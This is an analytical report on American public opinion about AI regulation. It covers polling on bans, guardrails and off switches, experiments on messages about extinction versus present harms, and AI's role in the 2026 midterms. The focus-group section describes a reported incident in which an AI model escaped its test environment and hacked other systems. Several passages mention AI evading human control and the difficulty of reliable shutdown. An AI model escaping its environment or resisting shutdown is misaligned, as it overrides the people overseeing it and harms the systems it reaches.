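Sixty-three percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over guardrails. At most 21% would choose it both times, so at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of those who chose it over no regulation, do not prefer it to guardrails. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully quote the figure that favors their side.

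Support for keeping data centres out also fell, by 19 points, when the alternative included guardrails. The guardrails in that question covered job protections such as retraining, so safety rules may not account for the whole drop.

Guardrails drew the strongest support, but the 78% figure is less impressive than it looks because the question gave only reasons to support them. In the full wording, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), voters read that guardrails would stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. The question mentioned no drawbacks of guardrails and no benefits of going without them, such as faster innovation.

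Other questions did include objections, usually that a policy would slow innovation, create red tape or give the government too much control. On those questions, between 59% and 71% of voters supported testing or reviewing AI models, which is probably a better estimate of support for oversight than 78%.

Support ranged from 59% to 71%, and the objections don't explain the difference, because voters read much the same ones at both ends. The 71% was for a bill in Congress, and the 59% was for safety testing that the federal government had already been arranging with AI companies. Support for the testing was 7 points lower than for the bill among Republicans (65% compared with 72%) and 16 points lower among Democrats (56% compared with 72%). Some Democrats may have been reluctant to endorse anything the Trump administration was doing.

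The survey's highest figures came from agree/disagree questions about control, where 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Acquiescence bias probably raised both figures, but even if it added 20 points to each, more than 60% would still agree with each statement.

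A bigger problem is that voters weren't told what the off switch would be. The institute notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Voters who don't know this may think they are agreeing to something as simple as the emergency stop on an escalator. If a guaranteed off switch meant years of delay, some of the 86% might change their minds.

In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the answers were similar. This is some evidence that the institute's online panels are reliable. But YouGov used the same wording, so the comparison can't show whether the wording was fair.

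### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

Campaign groups' polls don't consistently find more support than other polls do. Demand Progress (2025), from a progressive campaign group, reports that 76% of Americans thought AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 12% disagreed. Respondents had just been asked a question suggesting that people might soon use AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons. That order could easily have raised support, but Quinnipiac, a university pollster with no campaign to promote, found support 10 points higher for independent standards.

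A sponsor can also bring party loyalty into a question. In a December 2025 poll, Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. The answers partly measure what Democrats think of Trump. But the idea was also unpopular in an AI Policy Institute poll whose question didn't mention Trump. Only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them set their own rules with no time limit.

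Academic polls about regulation in general have found smaller majorities than most polls about safety tests. In June and July 2026, 68% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. In a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). Support may be lower because "regulation" reminds people of paperwork, while testing sounds like what already happens with cars and medicines.

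Polls by organisations that want faster AI development have had mixed results. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, majorities favoured government regulation and independent testing, but people also wanted the United States to advance in AI.

Time reported that in a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The result was much closer in a UK poll published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank friendly to the technology industry, in which 43% of adults gave priority to responsible development and 39% to staying at the frontier.

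The polls differ in wording as well as country. "Staying at the frontier" sounds like success, while "as fast as possible" sounds reckless. The American question also described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists. Each sponsor made its own option sound better, or the option it opposes sound worse, than a rival would have. This doesn't show that either sponsor did so deliberately, but it is a reason to check the wording of a question before relying on the result.

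### What happens when safety has a cost?

When a poll offers a choice between caution and speed, Americans usually choose caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted rapid progress. In a Fox News poll that December, about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to managing the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Few people like to choose an option that sounds careless, so these questions probably overstate how many would accept slower progress.

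Change Research, an American polling company, asked more directly about losing the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in the company's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might fall behind. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it. A year earlier, the company found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

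Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Quinnipiac did not ask them to choose between safety and staying ahead.

Polls also differ on how much Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives the result in its title. But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (July 2026), only 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader. Three times as many people in Pew's survey thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, though many weren't sure. Warnings about losing the lead may not worry people who think the United States is already behind.

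Public support for an AI policy falls most clearly when the policy would reduce American control. In early 2026 the AI governance nonprofit Fathom surveyed 2,036 Americans, and 47% supported international cooperation on AI. Support fell to 34% when cooperation would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Support for child safety and for holding companies accountable persisted despite similar trade-offs, such as higher costs for taxpayers.

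The AI Policy Institute also found relatively weak support for an international approach. After reading that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% of the voters it polled backed shared safety standards with other countries and 26% were opposed. This matters most for a ban on superintelligence, which would achieve little if other countries ignored it. A campaign for a ban would also have to defend an international agreement, which many people who like the idea of a ban may not support.

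Most of the drawbacks mentioned in these polls are vague. "Slower innovation" doesn't specify who would be harmed, and losing a lead doesn't necessarily mean losing a war or a job. A harder question would ask whether people would accept tighter rules that delayed a cancer treatment by five years, since medical research is the one area where most Americans expect AI to help. Another would state the cost in dollars per household. Without questions like these, the polls show that most people reject speed for its own sake, but not how much they would give up for safety.

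### How firmly do people hold these views?

Even if these percentages are accurate, they may not reflect lasting opinions. Few people have studied AI policy, so many may form an opinion only when a pollster asks, and an opinion formed that quickly can disappear just as quickly. Support for banning slaughterhouses, for example, fell by more than half in some later surveys that explained the ban and gave the arguments on both sides.

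The best evidence for doubting the polls is that opinion gets weaker as the questions get more specific. In early 2025, the AI Policy Institute (2025) tested two descriptions of a bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. Support was 56% with one and 47% with the other, and about a third of respondents weren't sure either time. In Annenberg's spring 2026 survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI and 15% thought the states should, but 33% didn't know.

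Many people also want the government to act on AI but don't trust it to do the job well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% thought that neither party could be trusted to handle AI. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit AI companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public. An opponent of a particular bill can therefore agree that AI needs rules but argue that these officials, or these companies, shouldn't write them.

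If the public's preference for AI oversight were as weak as the sceptic suggests, it should change with the wording and the sponsor, but it mostly hasn't. Respondents preferred oversight in every version of the AI Policy Institute's questions, and in polls by universities, Fox News and a think tank that wants America to win the AI race. Unlike the slaughterhouse ban, safety testing for AI kept the support of at least 59% of voters when they read that it could slow innovation and give the government too much influence. So the sceptic's comparison works better for a ban on advanced AI than for safety testing.

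If support came from ignorance, it should also be much lower among people who know AI well. Annenberg's summer survey allows a rough test:

| How often people had used AI in the past month | Said the government had done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| Never | 71% |
| A few times or less | 70% |
| Many times or almost every day | 63% |

Support was lower among heavy AI users, but a large majority of them were still in favor, and only 6% thought there was too much regulation. People can use a chatbot every day and know nothing about the proposed laws, so this is evidence about familiarity with AI, not familiarity with policy.

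Polls conflict on how support varies with age. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of people under 30 said the government had done too little, the highest share of any age group. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters under 35 were the least concerned about AI, and only 50% of them preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters. The surveys differ in both their questions and their samples. Annenberg recruits its panel at random, while the institute used people who had signed up to take surveys, and young people who do that may not be typical of their age group. The institute's overall results are more reliable than its results for age groups.

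A more direct way to find out whether people hold an opinion firmly is to ask them again. Annenberg re-interviewed 93% of its spring respondents in the summer, and the share who thought there was too little regulation rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Annenberg didn't publish the correlation between people's two answers on regulation. For AI's expected impact, the correlation was 0.64, close to the 0.66 for how often people said they had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's impact would probably have been less consistent than that if most people had been answering at random.

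None of this shows how support would hold up against determined opposition. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey read one sentence of criticism, whereas a campaign can run advertisements for months. Support for background checks on gun buyers was 17 to 42 points lower in ballot measures than in polls. A similar drop would leave independent safety standards, which had 86% support in September, with 44% to 69% of the vote.

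## Which messages about AI risk change minds?

Most Americans support safety rules for AI companies, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Campaigners who want people to give AI a higher priority disagree about what to say. Some would tell people plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others would lead with a present-harm frame, which stresses harms that people already feel or expect soon, such as lost jobs or danger to children.

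### Speak plainly, or start with jobs and children?

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who fear extinction from AI should say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners treat the belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. Soares suspects that many of his colleagues mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly.

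The case for focusing messages on AI's present harms comes from people who also worry about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. Internet searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political activity.

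They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe, so a title like that of Soares's book may catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, which few would guess. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feels unrealistic.
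- People engage more easily with information that they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and the films that depict one make it look like fiction.

The evidence for all three effects comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the effects apply to AI. They discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected American opinion on nuclear weapons although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, an extinction warning may work when people know of a real event that resembles the catastrophe it describes.

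Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for companies, which could also reduce the largest risks. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. William MacAskill saw this risk in promoting a means instead of the goal, so such a campaign has to ask for the broader laws from the start.

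### How 18 messages ranked

To find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, the team tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. The sample was weighted to match the country on traits including age, education and 2024 presidential vote. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

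Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. All three messages about children did well, so that theme depended least on the exact wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately, and people were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

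The ranking of the messages is fairly precise, because each appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). The ranking of the themes is less certain, because each theme had only three messages, which can't represent everything a campaigner might say about it. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's average too.

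Like any best-worst ranking, this one shows which messages people prefer, not which ones change their views. Suppose 80 out of 100 people already want AI regulation because they worry about jobs. All 80 prefer the message about jobs, which convinces none of the other 20. Only ten people prefer the message about extinction, but it convinces five of the 20. The jobs message would rank first, although the extinction message would persuade more people to support regulation.

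An experiment by the research group AI Impacts suggests that campaigners who choose messages by how compelling people find them could pick ones that are relatively poor at changing minds. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in 2024, about 500 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate. Ten of the arguments were about real dangers, and the eleventh was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The dummy ranked third for how compelling readers found it, but third from last for raising their estimates. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so these rankings could owe a lot to chance.

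In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-ranked theme, jobs, may therefore worry people without leading them to contact a representative.

### Do warnings of extinction change what people believe?

The largest randomised tests come from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run from February to June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

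The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is the best evidence for speaking plainly, because the comparison group read nothing. But the effect is small, and the researchers measured it immediately after people had read several headlines with the same message. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, so they may not be typical of either country.

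AI Impacts found an even smaller effect. After people read one of the ten real arguments, their estimates of the danger rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average, from a starting average of 24% across all participants. Across the main survey, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. AI Impacts describes the project as small and scrappy. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

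The effect may not hold when people also see counterarguments. In AI Impacts' first round, which listed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The round had only 40 participants, but the result matters because campaigners can expect their opponents to respond.

Soares tried the direct approach at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised objections for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

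Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a large change, but people chose from seven broad ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The change was largest among people who said they had previously known little about the subject:

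| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People reported their earlier familiarity only after the event. Some who had just learned a lot may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would exaggerate the pattern. The expert row also depends on just two people who lowered their estimates.

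There was no control group, so some of the change may come from being asked the same question twice, or from a wish to agree with the speaker. The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event shows that people who choose to hear about extinction can become more worried about it, but not how people who would never go to such a talk would react.

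Noah Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, found larger effects in a pilot study from about early 2025. He had 100 Americans each read one of four texts, which took about three minutes. The texts presented expert opinion, AI systems that follow their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about humanity gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

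These figures are weak evidence of persuasion. Wilson didn't ask people's views beforehand or include a group that read nothing. He asked readers how the text had changed their views, which made it obvious that he expected a change. Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives. The story had the highest average scores, but the differences between texts could easily be due to chance. With 25 readers per text, the margin of error on a difference in percentages is about 28 points.

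### Do these warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

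In all groups, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. A campaigner can therefore mention extinction without much risk of making the audience care less about jobs or deepfakes.

The complaint also concerns institutions, which these experiments didn't study. A government office has a limited budget and staff, so it can neglect present harms even if the public cares about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the complaint, in which talk of extinction distracts from present harms by attracting hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both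 the investment and the fear.

### Do messages about jobs and justice do better?

If jobs are the best theme, a warning about jobs should change what people want from the government. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested such warnings on 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (summarised in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three randomly chosen groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no date.

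With the three groups combined, the warnings modestly raised concern about unemployment but had almost no effect on support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies. Warnings with earlier dates weren't more alarming. Only the 2060 version significantly raised people's worry about losing their own jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable.

This is a better test of persuasion than the ranking, because it had a control group and measured policy views. But it mainly tested whether urgency matters, and a message about a particular worker might be more persuasive than a forecast. The answers are also from early 2024, and Americans have since become more worried about jobs.

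Another message about AI's present harms appeals to justice. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to describe AI as a technology that repeats society's biases, give real examples of the people it harms, and invoke the principle that everyone deserves just treatment. One of its examples is police software that relies on past arrest rates and so sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods that the police already watch too closely.

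The advice draws partly on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults from July 2022 to March 2023. Each had a control group that read no message. The second divided 2,931 people among the control group and twelve messages, including appeals to fairness, rights and justice, so each group had only about 225 people. The justice message made people more likely to recognise that biased AI harms poor and minority communities. But they had just read that AI was harming those communities, so the result partly shows that they accepted the message. The evidence that the appeal to justice also led people to think about solutions comes mostly from interviews and focus groups.

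These findings are a poor guide to messages about catastrophe. Nearly all the survey questions were about bias, data and regulation, and some of the fieldwork predates the release of ChatGPT. FrameWorks Institute also wanted to make people *less* afraid of an AI takeover. It recommends telling them that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had thought AI might take over, and they began to describe AI as a tool that humans can control.

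That reassurance may be unjustified, because a computer system doesn't have to be conscious to do serious damage. It also means that messages about present harms don't always lead to concern about catastrophe. A message that describes AI as a tool that repeats human prejudice may win support for audits but make later warnings about losing control of AI harder to believe.

### Who gives the warning, and what has already happened?

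Campaigners often support their warnings by saying that the people who build AI are worried too. But AI Impacts found that the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. This may be because it cited a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. Half of the participants had started with estimates above 11%, so the experts' view may have seemed reassuring.

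Conservative focus groups in the summer of 2026 had a similar problem with company leaders. The research firm Engagious played scripts to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The scripts in the first round, on 28 and 29 July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

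For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident in which an AI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives who heard this version no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* had predicted that frightening behaviour by AI systems would give campaigners such opportunities, and had warned them not to become fearmongers.

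The contrast between the rounds is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The groups also met on different dates, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. Focus groups can't show how many conservatives nationwide the script would convince.

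The script that worked used both sides' advice. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with specific laws. Engagious had expected to need to start with present concerns to gain people's trust, but not to need a real example as well.

Even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So campaigners who want only these laws may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is possible. That belief probably matters more for costly proposals such as a ban on more powerful AI, which far fewer people support when they can choose safety rules instead. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

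How campaigners describe the danger may matter as much as the evidence. A volunteer who canvassed for a congressional candidate in New York reported in *voters are surprisingly open to talking about ai risk* (2026) that about 90% of the voters who stopped to talk were willing to have a full conversation about AI. They responded well to phrases such as "we could lose control over it", but the volunteer thought that telling people everyone will die soon would only demotivate them.

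One commenter doubted that these voters meant the same thing by "losing control". The commenter argued that most people take it to mean that companies, governments and employers will use AI in ways ordinary citizens can't influence. Quinnipiac's September poll gives this some support, since more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. A vague phrase can win support for a safety law from people who have different ideas of what the law should prevent.

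### Why did extinction come last?

A warning of extinction also appeals to self-interest, so its low rank doesn't show that people reject appeals to their own safety. The leading themes don't show that self-interest works best either, because many respondents seem to have been thinking of other people's jobs and children. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though most Americans of that age have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second of the six themes.

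Extinction may rank low because it feels remote. Trippenbach and colleagues think it feels that way because nobody has experienced anything like it. Distance in time is probably not the main problem. Menon and Zhang's participants were no more worried when the date was closer, although they were reading about jobs. In the Engagious groups, a recent example seemed more persuasive than a close date.

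A recent example may also help by making the risk more believable. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones, but would have about as much impact if they happened. Conservatives in the first Engagious round likewise saw catastrophe as speculative.

Yet many people who believe in the danger still give it a low priority. In the poll of American voters that Jain described, more than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction didn't name AI among their two most important issues. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36% of the Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction put other priorities first, often mentioning climate change.

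The third possible explanation, that people dislike thinking about death, has the least support. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring mass death to mind, scored better than those about inequality and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also raised concern about existential harms, when they should have lowered it if reminders of death made people reject the message. People may still avoid a subject they find believable and upsetting, but experiments can miss this because they pay participants to keep reading.

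A fourth explanation is that people feel powerless. The ranking was meant to find messages that would make people act, but a petition may seem like a weak response to the risk of extinction. Americans in Coleman and colleagues' 2024 survey thought ordinary citizens could do much less than governments to reduce that risk. If people feel the same way about AI, they might choose a message about chatbots and children because they can imagine a law that would help.

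A randomised test could separate some of these explanations by giving people the same extinction warning with or without an example of a real incident, and with or without a specific law to support. If adding the incident made the warning more effective, the problem would be disbelief or distance, and if adding the law did, the problem would be powerlessness.

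## Has public concern about AI changed votes and policy?

A message may persuade many people without changing the law. Voters may favour a policy but choose candidates for other reasons. The parties may take the same position on it, or none, so people can't vote for or against it. Or a small group of opponents may care about it much more than its many supporters do.

Suppose 700 out of 1,000 voters want mandatory safety tests for AI, 100 oppose them and the rest have no opinion. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who backs the tests gains 7 votes and loses 10, even though supporters outnumber opponents seven to one. Companies that don't want the tests can also pay for lobbyists and advertisements.

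### How many voters put AI first?

Seismic, a group that works to raise awareness of AI risk, reported in 2025 that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment among their concerns. AI was still a low priority for American voters just before the November 2026 midterm elections. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.

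If an issue makes 0.5% of the electorate switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 1 percentage point, and few races are that close. But in battleground states, where slightly more people named AI, it ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. Hashim and colleagues call this remarkable because AI had affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. They also note that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet people who vote on those issues alone can still swing elections.

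Exit polls gave a very different impression. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) also reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue.

Most of the gap between 0.5% and 56% probably comes from differences between the questions. The exit poll named AI and data centres, and naming an issue tends to make it look more important, as in Pew's 2008 survey. A voter can also have several major reasons for a choice but only one most important issue. The open question is better evidence of what voters had on their minds, but it misses concerns that affected their choice without coming first.

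### Why had the parties avoided AI?

Until recently, political parties hardly mentioned AI, so people had little chance to vote on it. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They preregistered it, filing their plan before collecting the data.

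Three groups of participants each read a different statement by a fictitious politician, and a fourth group read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised to promote AI and automation because they would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician promised to protect workers because jobs would disappear and conditions would get worse. The third statement combined the two. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

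Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement mainly affected pessimists, and the pessimistic one mainly made optimists more concerned about jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties look for issues that divide voters and bring out supporters, and that AI did neither. They add that parties may have been unsure which voters would gain or lose from it.

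The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what campaigners on AI risk say, raised demand for intervention the most and didn't significantly reduce willingness to sign, although the subtitle of their paper says that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. All three statements were about the economy, so the experiment didn't test warnings of catastrophe. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views.

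A bigger limitation is that the fictitious politician had no party. Voters often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from the party they already support, so AI could become divisive once one party takes it up as an issue. Neither party had done so when the experiment ended, the day before the 2024 presidential election.

### What candidates said in 2026

Two years later, AI was a regular theme of Democratic campaigns. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, just ahead of crime.

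Electricity bills were a prominent campaign issue. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, use a lot of power, and many voters blame them for higher electricity prices. In 2025, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share", GZERO Media reported. In 2026, the Democrats' campaign committee for the House of Representatives attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for data centre developers. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

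WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for its clients, says that candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Some Republicans used these themes against their opponents. A super PAC backed by Donald Trump criticised Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. (A super PAC is a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

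Campaigns talked about present harms more often than extinction, as Trippenbach and colleagues had advised. One advertisement in Montana did feature the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause extinction. The emphasis on present harms doesn't show that talking about them won more votes, because campaigns choose what to say partly from polls and partly by copying each other.

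### What did the campaign groups' money achieve?

AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to Transformer's spending tracker, which Gage cites. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million. A different tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), puts the total at $79 million.

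| Network | Main donors | Aim | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose, and won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
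| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make accepting AI industry money a political liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

The side that wanted more regulation spent more, but much of its money came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Leading the Future could have spent more, since it had more than $20 million left at the end. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

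Party explains the election results better than views on AI do. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. Public First's winning candidates included Democrats in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while Republicans it backed lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida. Its one notable Republican winner was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

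The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is also less impressive than it looks. Gage counts eleven wins out of eleven, but this includes the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him, so they defeated ten people. Nine were Republicans, who lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats that year. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

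Win rates can also overstate a super PAC's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, backed the winner in about 92% of its races. But its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.
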